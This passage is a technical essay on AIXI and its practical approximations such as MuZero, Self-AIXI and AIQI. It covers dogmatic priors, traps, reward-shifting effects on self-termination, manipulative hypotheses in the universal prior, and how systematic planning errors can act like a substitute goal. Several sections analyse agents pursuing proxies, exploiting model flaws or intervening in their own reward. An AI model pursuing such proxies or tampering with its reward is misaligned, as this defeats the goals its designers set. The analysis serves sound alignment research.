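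Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, and their theorem is much more general than the example. For any computable policy and any small number $\varepsilon$, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than $\varepsilon$. This prior still gives every computable environment some weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are almost exactly 0.99 and 0.01. Such an AIXI might guess only one bit in three correctly in a prediction task, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent has a finite lifetime, *every* policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. Calling an agent AIXI therefore doesn't restrict what it does until we specify its prior.

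They also constructed an *indifference prior* for an agent that lives $m$ steps. Each program on their altered machine begins with $m$ random bits that scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Every action then has the same expected result, so all policies are equally good and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

The same paper shows that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything, so the property has little value. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment reproduces their shared history up to the point where they first differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's choice and 0 forever for the rival's. No rival can therefore dominate the policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this theorem to policies that choose at random. A well-known measure of intelligence, proposed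 by Shane Legg and Hutter, averages an agent's value over all environments by their prior weight, and AIXI gets the top score by definition. But Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

How worrying this is depends on whether anyone would end up with such a prior. Leike and Hutter call their altered machines unnatural, and on an ordinary machine a hypothesis that singles out one policy needs bits to describe that policy. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate to and from a standard one still leaves the standard to be chosen. It also wouldn't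 exclude much, since with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program with 7 extra bits.

AIXI's estimate of the value of *its own* policy still converges to the true value while it follows that policy. In the example above, it expects and receives 0.1 per step. It is wrong about what would happen if it stopped following the policy, but it never does, so it never discovers the error.

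### Exploration and traps

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it considers worthwhile. *Thompson sampling* does this by drawing one hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its current weight, and following the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before drawing again. In the example, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of picking the hypothesis that leaving is rewarded, so the agent takes 100 draws on average to leave. It then receives a reward of 1 and permanently discards the hypothesis that had kept it from leaving.

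*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best value still available shrinks to zero in any environment the agent considers possible. This is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality because it concerns an average over possible histories, but AIXI still doesn't achieve it. The paper also shows that the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time, assuming the agent can recover from its mistakes.

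Without that assumption, the remedy can be disastrous. Suppose the pessimistic hypothesis in the example is true, so leaving earns zero forever. Until it leaves, the agent has the same experience as when the hypothesis is false, so its weights are also the same. It will therefore eventually draw the wrong hypothesis, leave, and earn nothing from then on, whereas AIXI with the dogmatic prior would have stayed and kept its reward of 0.1.

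A situation like this, from which no later action can escape, is a *trap*. By the definitions of asymptotic optimality, the trapped agent is now optimal, because it gets zero value and zero is the best value still available. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this flaw and thought it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. The title of *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) refers to the harm such exploration can do to the agent. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about BayesExp, a version of AIXI with extra exploration that is weakly asymptotically optimal under any universal prior. BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

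MuZero can safely explore at random because a lost game of Go ends and the next starts from an empty board. An agent in the physical world has no such reset, and it can't test whether an action is irreversible without taking it. A commenter in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that forced exploration is the wrong remedy anyway, because an agent with a good prior already explores as much as it should. If the prior is bad, the commenter argued, forced exploration may not rule out every harmful hypothesis, and those that remain can cause a disaster later. This seems right, but it means that good exploration depends entirely on the prior.

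### Rewards below zero

All these results concern how much reward AIXI gets. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) contains an odder result about the agent's preferences.

Because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, the probabilities that the mixture assigns to the possible next perceptions $e$ can add up to less than 1. After history $h$ and action $a$, the shortfall is

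$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h, a).$$

Martin and colleagues interpret semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities of the next perception sum to less than 1, as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning it will receive no more perceptions and take no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximizes value treats death exactly as it would treat a permanent state with a reward of 0. The reward is 0 because a future with no perceptions adds nothing to the sum of rewards, not because anyone chose that number.

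Death has value 0, so it is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning with an endless task, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same amount. But if one action earns 0.5 per step forever and another is certain to kill the agent, the subtraction changes their values from 0.5 and 0 to $-0.5$ and 0, and an agent that would have lived kills itself.

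The proof covers an agent that already knows its environment. AIXI has to estimate the danger, and its estimate is biased because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two environments that are identical except that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. After surviving 44 steps, it considers the dangerous environment about a hundred times less likely than the safe one, whichever it is actually in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes goes to zero. It may still correctly believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

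They suggest that designers might exploit the effect by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, though they admit that a suicidal agent is dangerous too. More generally, two reward scales that look equivalent to a designer can give AIXI opposite aims. A designer can prevent this by including death in the model with an explicit reward that shifts along with the others. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies wider classes of utility functions for AIXI and other ways to value histories that break off. For instance, if the agent assumed the worst possible reward for the missing probability, subtracting 1 from every reward would leave its choices unchanged.

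Other reinforcement learners can show the same effect. When a game penalizes every step and gives no rewards or penalties after it ends, the learner has a reason to finish quickly, even by losing.

### Hypotheses built to manipulate the agent

The dogmatic prior arises only with an unusual choice of universal Turing machine, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior may contain hostile hypotheses even with an ordinary one. Some very short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that agents use the universal prior and that their own universe is one of its hypotheses. They could then make the part of their universe that serves as the hypothesis's output match an agent's observations for a long time. Once the hypothesis had gained enough weight, they could change its predictions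 to make the agent act in their interest.

The argument compares how many bits each hypothesis needs. An honest hypothesis has to describe the laws of the agent's universe and then locate the agent's sensors in it, which might take, say, 100 bits more. If the manipulators can identify a thousand important agents and divide their efforts equally among them, specifying one of those agents takes only about 10 bits. If their universe is also easy to describe, their hypothesis could outweigh the honest one.

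These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The manipulators would also have to predict the agent's observations as accurately as the honest hypothesis does, which probably means simulating the agent's world inside their own. The universal prior doesn't penalize computing time, so the need for this simulation doesn't protect AIXI, but it would protect any practical system that favours fast hypotheses. Manipulators in different universes may also want different things, and some of their efforts would cancel out.

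A more mathematical reply is that the universal prior makes only a limited number of prediction errors. Each time the manipulators predict something false, their hypothesis loses weight, so they can't deceive the agent about its observations indefinitely. But the limit doesn't determine when the errors occur, and one error at the wrong moment could lead the agent into a trap. The manipulators may also avoid making false predictions that the agent can check, by predicting a terrible result for an action they want to prevent. If the agent believes them, it never takes the action and never tests the prediction, so their hypothesis keeps its weight, as the dogmatic one does.

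Only the dogmatic prior result has been proved, but both it and the speculation about manipulators describe how an agent can maximize expected reward perfectly and still follow someone else's policy for as long as it exists.

### What a proof would have to add

Cannell's argument depends on a theorem that an agent given a utility function will perform well by that function in the actual world, which existing results don't establish. A proof would need a condition on the prior that rules out dogmatic and manipulative hypotheses, or at least keeps their weight below what the agent could gain by testing them. It would also have to deal with traps, situations from which the agent can't recover. Assuming that all mistakes are recoverable would simplify the mathematics but exclude the actual world, where people want to use such agents. The alternative is to give the agent enough knowledge to recognize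 a trap before entering it, perhaps from a human mentor, as in the design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter.

A theorem about reward would not be enough either, because the agent may intervene in how it receives reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the paper that introduced that design, accepts that AIXI is Bayes-optimal but argues that, for this reason, it "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks". The proof would need a utility function that refers to the task itself, and a reason to expect the agent's hypotheses to represent the task correctly.

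To be useful for MuZero, the theorem would also have to hold for approximations of AIXI, but Bayes-optimality carries over to them very poorly. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of $2^{-30}$ in AIXI's average value, slightly less than a billionth. A planner could come within a billionth of that average and still earn nothing in that environment. The real world surely takes far more than 30 bits to describe. Proofs about Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions, use AIXI's performance as their target, so they can't solve this problem. Evidence that a practical planner resembles AIXI would have to be about how it behaves in the environments where people will use it.

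## How closely MuZero approximates AIXI

Cannell called MuZero "a more practical approximation" of an AIXI that pursues a given utility. "Approximation" could mean convergence, bounded loss or mere resemblance, and these support different conclusions about which of AIXI's properties MuZero inherits.

An algorithm converges to AIXI if the gap between their performances shrinks to zero as the algorithm gets more computing time or experience. Convergence alone doesn't limit how large the gap is at any particular time. For example, an agent that acted at random for its first trillion steps and then imitated AIXI perfectly would converge, but at one step per second the random phase would last about 32,000 years.

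A bounded loss means that a particular algorithm, with fixed computational resources, falls short of AIXI's performance by at most a known amount. Saying that MuZero resembles AIXI is a much weaker claim. Both predict rewards, plan ahead and choose the action that looks best, but two agents can share these features and still behave quite differently.

Cannell's argument depends on a bounded loss, measured by the utility that the designers specified and in the environments where people will use the system. Suppose an ideal agent would make 1,000 diamond tools, and a theorem guaranteed that a practical planner would make at least 90 per cent as many. The planner would then make at least 900 tools, whatever its networks had learned, and designers could be sure that it hadn't left the mine to collect light blue wool. Convergence would be nearly as useful if its rate were known, because designers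 could then tell when the gap would be small. A planner that merely resembled the ideal agent might still leave to collect wool.

### Making AIXI computable

AIXI*tl*, Hutter's reduced version of AIXI, searches over policies instead of environments. In every cycle it runs each policy that fits within $l$ bits and $t$ steps. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. To exclude policies that overestimate their reward, it admits only those for which it has found a proof, up to a certain length, that the estimate never exceeds the reward AIXI would expect from that policy. Hutter proved that no policy meeting these conditions gives a higher estimate than AIXI*tl* does.

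This guarantee compares AIXI*tl* only with policies that are short and come with a proof. A neural network takes many millions of bits to describe, but even $l = 100$, which is room for about a dozen characters of text, allows about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ policies of the maximum length alone. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) proposed replacing both the enumeration and the proofs with statistical sampling.

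*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that was feasible to run. By 2012, the program had learned noughts and crosses, poker and Pacman. It keeps the outline of Hutter's equation, but replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, and the exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

Context tree weighting converts the history into bits and predicts each new bit from the ones just before it. The simplest model only counts how often 0 and 1 have occurred, regardless of the bits before them. A more complex model keeps separate counts for the cases where the last bit was 0 and where it was 1, and may divide those cases again by the bit before that. Each way of dividing the cases is a tree. The number of possible trees grows from 5 at a maximum depth of two to 677 at depth four and 458,330 at depth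 five.

The method averages over all the trees at once. At each node above the maximum depth it computes

$$P_w = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{count}} + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{(0)} P_w^{(1)},$$

where $P_{\text{count}}$ is the probability that the node's own counts give to the bits seen there, and $P_w^{(0)}$ and $P_w^{(1)}$ are the results for its two branches. Simpler trees start with more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI. Suppose the maximum depth is one, each count starts at one half, and the method sees eight alternating bits. The tree that looks one bit back gives them 70 times the probability that the other tree does, so it now has 70/71 of the weight, or about 99 per cent.

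This is Bayesian learning, but over a much smaller class of hypotheses than AIXI's. For example, a tree of depth 96 can't represent a rule that depends on something 97 bits ago. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the method so that designers can supply the trees with background knowledge, written as logical statements about the history.

When Monte Carlo AIXI's search reaches the edge of its tree of imagined actions, it picks random actions up to its horizon and adds up the rewards predicted by its mixture of tree models. MuZero would use its value network at this point. Monte Carlo AIXI has no learned value function, so any mistake about the goal must come from its reward predictions. With enough simulations, it finds the best plan under its mixture, but if the environment lies outside that mixture, more search does not bring it closer to AIXI.

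### Replacing search with self-prediction

AIXI's planning is wasteful because it restarts its calculation after every perception. MuZero saves some of this work by training its policy network to imitate the results of its search. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that this practice works well but has little theory behind it. To provide some theory, they define an ideal agent, Self-AIXI, that relies on learning instead of search.

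Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies. The second mixture predicts the agent's own next action from the actions it has taken so far. After history $h$, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a\ Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the return it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards acts as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's equation has a maximum for every future cycle, while this one has a single maximum. The chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicted, and it becomes new data for $\zeta$. The agent therefore comes to predict better behaviour from itself, and then improves on that. MuZero's policy prior and search improve each other in much the same way.

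The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's as it gains experience, in any environment $\mu$ that the agent considers possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\left[V_\xi^*(h_{<t}) - V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy, $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V_\xi^*$ is the value AIXI expects to obtain, given its own beliefs. The expectation is over what happens in the real environment, but the values inside the brackets are averages over all environments. Catt and colleagues also prove that the two agents come to perform equally well in the real environment if Self-AIXI's beliefs about what would happen under AIXI's policy become accurate. This condition is demanding because Self-AIXI doesn't follow AIXI's policy while it learns.

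The main theorem has two assumptions of its own. One is that Self-AIXI's policy is among those in its mixture $\zeta$. The other, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. An invented example shows why this assumption is necessary. In each round of a game, the agent can press a button that gives a reward of 0.6 at the end of the round, or go through a door and pull one of two levers. One lever gives 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent knows which is which. If $\zeta$ predicts that the agent would pull either lever with equal probability, the agent values the door at 0.5 and presses the button. It would pull the lever that gives 1 if it went through the door, but it never does, so $\zeta$ is never updated on that choice. AIXI values the door at 1, because its equation includes a maximum for the second move.

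The assumption excludes such cases by limiting how much the agent's shortfall from the best achievable value can depend on its action. The expected shortfall after the worst action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, $1/\gamma$ is about 1.003, so the worst action can increase the expected shortfall by at most about 0.3 per cent. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. But the lever example requires only a known environment and two candidate policies, so the exceptions may be fairly ordinary.

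Catt and colleagues modified Monte Carlo AIXI so that it predicted its own actions during the search instead of choosing them at random. They compared it with the original on five small tasks, using 500 simulations per move and a single run of 10,000 steps on each task. In a maze, the modified agent averaged a reward of 1.08 per step at the end, against $-1.0$ for the original. It also scored higher in a task called Tiger (0.5 against $-0.29$) and on a 4×4 grid (0.24 against 0). The two agents performed about equally well in simplified poker and rock-paper-scissors. The original can also reach optimal play on these tasks with more data and computation, so the experiment suggests that self-prediction makes learning faster, though one run per task is weak evidence for this.

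The theorem supports MuZero's general approach by giving conditions under which an agent can replace AIXI's deep search with learned predictions of its own behaviour and still match AIXI's performance in the limit. It doesn't cover MuZero itself. Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI and updates both mixtures exactly, and Catt and colleagues warn that its guarantees no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces $\zeta$. MuZero's policy network is such a predictor. In their comparison of agents, they list Monte Carlo AIXI as Bayes-optimal, but not MuZero.

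MuZero's search gives it an advantage in the lever example, because it only has to look two moves ahead to find the right one. If the reward were much further away, it would lie beyond the search tree, and MuZero would have to rely on a value network trained on its own play. It could then avoid the door for the same reason as Self-AIXI.

### A universal agent with no model of the world

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions about Self-AIXI unjustified, a criticism they credit to Wyeth. They make the agent take a random action with a small probability at every step, so the agent in the example would occasionally go through the door and learn how it behaves there. They prove that this agent's value eventually stays within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best still achievable, without assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy.

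Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, an agent with no model of its environment. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to learn to predict the total reward over the next $H$ steps, given the history and a possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They prove that AIQI's value also eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best still achievable, both in its actual environment and under AIXI's mixture. The proof requires AIQI's mixture to contain a grain of truth, here a correct predictor of the agent's own returns, which is possible with a reflective oracle.

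The theorem gives explicit settings for AIQI. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and MuZero's Atari discount, AIQI has to predict returns over about 3,500 steps, distinguish more than 33,000 levels of return, and explore at random at most 3 times in 100,000 steps. The theorem doesn't give a time by which AIQI will be within the tolerance. Like other agents that never stop exploring, AIQI could fall into a trap and still count as optimal afterwards.

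AIQI differs most from AIXI when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a game in which an agent that starts a round with action 1 gets a reward of 1 if it repeats that action at every step, and nothing if it deviates. Starting with any other action earns a smaller reward, say 0.3. The agent watches a player who, after starting with action 1, completes the sequence only 15 per cent of the time. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 is worth 0.15, so it starts with a different action. AIXI learns the rules of the game from the same data and always chooses action 1. An agent may therefore match AIXI's value when it learns from its own actions, yet do much worse when it learns from recorded data.

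Kim and Lee compared a version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting with Monte Carlo AIXI on three of the small tasks, with eight runs of each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it doesn't search. On the 4×4 grid, Monte Carlo AIXI looked 12 moves ahead. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 17 million 12-move sequences, and Kim and Lee reduced the search to 40 simulations per move to keep the running time manageable. They note that Monte Carlo AIXI can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

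### AIXI and MuZero part by part

Monte Carlo AIXI is a useful intermediate case, because it is practical like MuZero but keeps more of AIXI's design.

| | AIXI | Monte Carlo AIXI | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Every computable environment | Trees that look back a fixed number of bits | Whatever its networks can express |
| Learning | Excludes programs that mispredict | Exact averaging over trees | Adjusts one set of parameters |
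| Predictions | Observations and rewards | Observations and rewards | Rewards, values and policies |
| Search | Every action and perception | Samples, then random play | Samples, guided by policy and value networks |
| Exploration | Planned, if the information is worth it | Partly planned, with random actions added in tests | By chance |
| Horizon | The agent's whole lifetime | A fixed number of steps | Discounted in Atari, the whole game in board games |
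| After deployment | Keeps learning | Keeps learning | Parameters stay fixed |

Because MuZero keeps only one set of parameters, it can't hold two competing hypotheses and plan to find out which is true. In the earlier example, action A gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and action B always gave 0.9. With three cycles remaining, AIXI began with A because it could switch to B if A failed. A single model that averaged the two hypotheses would predict 0.8 for A at every step, a total of 2.4, compared with 2.7 for B, so MuZero's search would prefer B. Its deterministic dynamics network can't represent a plan that depends on the outcome of A. Stochastic MuZero includes chance events in its search and could in principle represent such a plan.

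AIXI evaluates every plan to the end of the agent's lifetime, using the same hypotheses throughout. MuZero's estimate of a long plan's value, by contrast, can come mostly from its value network, which has no counterpart in AIXI's equation.

The convergence theorems for Self-AIXI and AIQI apply only if an agent keeps learning after deployment, because they describe what happens as its experience grows without limit. A finished copy of MuZero has stopped learning, so any gap between it and AIXI at the end of training is permanent.

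### Value equivalence

MuZero could still perform nearly as well as AIXI without resembling it, provided that its model is accurate about everything that matters for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study what such a model has to get right. Their starting point is the Bellman operator, which takes a function $v$ that scores states and looks one step ahead:

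$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')\right].$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state. A model's version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, uses predicted rewards and states. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model is value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues introduced value equivalence in 2020 and showed that when a model has limited capacity, training it for value equivalence can give better results than training it to predict everything.

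*Proper value equivalence* is less strict. It requires only that each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment:

$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi.$$

Many different models can meet this condition, even for all policies. In a small four-room world, Grimm and colleagues found a model that gave every policy the correct value even though the agent often moved diagonally in it, which the real rules forbid. They prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. For a designer who cares only about the reward, such a model would be better than an approximation of AIXI, since AIXI itself may not find the best policy.

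MuZero's training comes much less close to this standard. Grimm and colleagues show that a low value of a simplified MuZero loss, $\ell^\mu$, guarantees a small error for one policy, the one that generated the training data:

$$\left\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K} v_\pi \right\rVert_{d_\pi}^2 \le C\, \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[\ell^\mu\right], \qquad C = a(a+K+2), \quad a = \frac{\gamma^K(g+\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

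The left side measures how wrong the policy's value becomes after $K$ steps in the model. The subscript $d_\pi$ weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Each value target includes $n$ real rewards.

The derivation simplifies MuZero by using squared errors in place of its actual training loss, leaving out the policy network's training, and assuming that the search gives the same values as the value network. It also assumes that errors in the value estimate are "smooth", meaning that the largest error in any state is less than $g$ times the visit-weighted average error. Grimm and colleagues consider this a modest assumption and think their version captures the essence of the algorithm.

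With MuZero's Atari settings of $K = 5$, $n = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.997$, the bound is loose. The constant $g$ has to be greater than 1, because the largest error can't be smaller than the average, so $C$ is at least about 4,760. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the loss would have to be below about two millionths. If the value estimate is wrong only in rare states that make up a millionth of play, $g$ has to exceed 1,000, and $C$ rises to about a billion. The bound therefore guarantees little about unusual situations, where a proxy for the goal is most likely to go unnoticed.

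A model that is accurate for only one policy can also mislead the planner. Suppose the agent always turns left, and its model correctly values this at 0.5. The model values turning right at 0.2, but the true value is 0.9. The model is properly value equivalent for the agent's policy, but a planner that uses it will keep turning left and never discover the error. If the model overrated turning right instead, the planner would try it, and further training could correct the mistake. He and colleagues measured how accurate MuZero's model is for policies other than its own.

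Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the range of policies by storing past versions of MuZero's policy and training the model to predict their values too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across the 57 Atari games after 500 million frames. MuZero's store of old games may have some of the same effect. Neither comes close to covering all deterministic policies, of which there are about a million in a world with only ten states and four actions.

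### Large predictors as approximations

MuZero is no longer the most obvious candidate for a practical approximation of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the formal upper limit of machine intelligence and note that some algorithms approach it from below as they get more computation. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving at a steady rate. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't by itself tell an engineer how to build a combustion engine.

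Genewein and colleagues see a more practical route in large networks trained to predict sequences from many sources. In principle, a powerful enough network trained on sufficiently varied data would come to predict as Solomonoff's ideal method does. They therefore regard training a language model on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. They cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They also suggest that developers could deal with the arbitrary choice of universal machine by collecting as much data as possible from sources they care about, so that the data serve as the prior. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

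*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can outperform an idealized form of Solomonoff's method only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. It also offers preliminary evidence that this ideal reasonably describes modern AI systems. In any computable environment, the ideal predictor's total expected squared error stays below a limit that depends on the environment's complexity, however long it runs. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how far such guarantees hold when a practical network only approximates the ideal.

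Closely approximating ideal prediction would not be enough to approximate ideal planning. The agent with the dogmatic prior predicts its own rewards correctly but still misses most of the reward it could have earned. A planner also needs accurate predictions about actions it has never taken, and a bound on the errors along its actual path does not guarantee those. MuZero is further from the ideal in any case because its training is narrow.

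### What would settle the question

A theorem that supported Cannell's argument would use quantities developers can measure, such as the training loss and the number of simulations, to limit how much of the specified utility the agent loses. The limit would have to cover states that the agent might reach by following its plans but rarely visited in training. Grimm and colleagues identify two of the missing pieces: an account of how approximation affects value equivalence, and performance guarantees for arbitrary sets of policies.

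Experiments could provide evidence sooner. Researchers already train predictors on data from short programs with limited running time. They could use such programs as environments, keeping the set small enough to calculate the Bayes-optimal action exactly, and train MuZero-like agents of increasing size on some of them. They could then measure how much less utility these agents obtain than the exact planner in the held-out environments. If the gap shrank steadily as the networks and the search grew, a bounded loss would become more plausible. The held-out environments should include some where a proxy that matched the reward in training no longer does, because an agent could have a small average loss and still fail badly in those.

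## Whether errors in planning change the goal pursued

Cannell claimed that an imperfect model and a limited search make a planner less effective but do not change its goal. Testing this claim requires finding out how much of the specified utility a planner can lose through inaccurate predictions, and whether the loss comes from scattered mistakes or from consistently favouring something else.

### How much an inaccurate model can cost

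The standard result on inaccurate models is the *simulation lemma*, which compares the value of one policy in the real environment with its value in a model that has the same states and actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the largest error in any predicted reward. Let $d$ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If two next states are equally likely and the model gives them probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, for example, the error is 0.01. Then for every policy and every starting state,

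$$\left|V - \hat V\right| \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma d}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With MuZero's Atari discount of $\gamma = 0.997$, the largest possible value is about 333. A reward error of 0.01 adds at most 3.3 to the value error, or 1 per cent of that maximum. A transition error of 0.01 can add as much as 554, which exceeds the maximum, so the bound is uninformative. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the difference to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is squared in the transition term. A wrong transition puts the imagined agent in the wrong state for all the steps that follow, while a wrong reward affects only one step.

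Lobel and Parr show that part of the problem lies in the usual proof, which misplaces a further $d$ of probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much of the model's prediction still overlaps with reality, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-d/2)^t$. This gives

$$\left|V - \hat V\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-d/2)}.$$

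With perfect reward predictions and $d = 0.01$, the new bound is about 208, or 62 per cent of the maximum. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this one. In that case, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The true value is 333 and the model's estimate is 125, a difference of 208.

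A planner picks the policy that looks best, and it may underrate the best policy while overrating the one it picks, so its loss can be up to twice the value error. When the transition error $d$ is 0.01, twice the improved bound of 208 is more than the maximum possible loss of 333, so the bound guarantees nothing about the planner. For the bound to limit the loss to a tenth of the maximum, $d$ would have to be below about 0.0003.

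The lemma doesn't apply directly to MuZero, whose hidden states need not correspond to real ones. A simpler result in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) depends only on the scores a planner gives its candidate actions. If no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the chosen action is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. If the best action is better than the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, the planner will choose it.

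These results support Cannell when errors are small everywhere. A planner that provably gets 99 per cent of the achievable utility is still pursuing its goal, whatever the pattern of its errors. But the guarantee has to cover every state and action the planner considers, and training measures errors only on data the agent has collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma that measures the model's error on such data, which connects the bound to the training loss. However, a low training loss is weak evidence about actions the agent has rarely tried.

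### What selection does to errors

As Millidge warned, a planner tends to pick plans that its model overrates. Suppose all the available plans are equally good, and each plan's score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, that plan's score is too high by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, the average error rises to about 3.9.

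This does the agent no harm, since the plans are equally good. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 plans is about 2.5 better than an average plan, and the one the planner chooses is about 1.8 better. With 10,000 plans, the figures are 3.9 and 2.7. Even if the errors are three times as large as the differences between plans, searching 10,000 plans instead of 100 raises the true value of the chosen plan from 0.8 to 1.2 above average. As Cannell says, errors of this kind waste much of the planner's effort, but more search still leads to better plans.

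The conclusion changes if a few plans have very large errors. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a flaw in the model, which predicts a value of 10 for it when the true value is $-5$, and suppose the model predicts at most 4 for every other plan. These flawed plans add only 0.015 to the model's average error. A planner that considers 10 plans has a 1 per cent chance of finding one. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 1,000 plans, and with 10,000 the planner is almost certain to find one and choose it. More search then makes the agent perform worse, although its model and utility function haven't changed.

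### Errors that act like a goal

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. A plan's predicted value can be divided into three parts:

$$\hat Q(p) = Q(p) + b(p) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $Q(p)$ is the plan's true value under the specified goal, and $b(p)$ is the systematic part of the error, which depends on features of the plan. Without noise, a planner with this error behaves exactly like a perfect planner given $Q + b$ as its objective.

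Suppose a Minecraft agent repeatedly chooses between mining for diamonds, which is worth 1, and collecting wool, which is worth 0. If its estimate of each option's value has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the agent collects wool about 24 times in 100. Halving the noise reduces this to about 8 times. If the agent's value network instead overrates wool by 1.5 every time, the agent always collects wool, and averaging repeated estimates doesn't help because they all contain the same error.

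Since the value network is part of the planner, this is a counterexample to Cannell's stronger claim that planning errors can't direct strong optimization towards the wrong utility. It doesn't refute his weaker claim that they don't necessarily do so.

Much of the error in MuZero's estimates is probably systematic. A trained network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so its errors don't average out over repeated visits to a position. Networks also tend to treat similar inputs alike, so a network that overrates wool in one cave is likely to overrate it in the next. The direction of the error may still vary between situations, in which case the error wouldn't amount to any recognizable goal.

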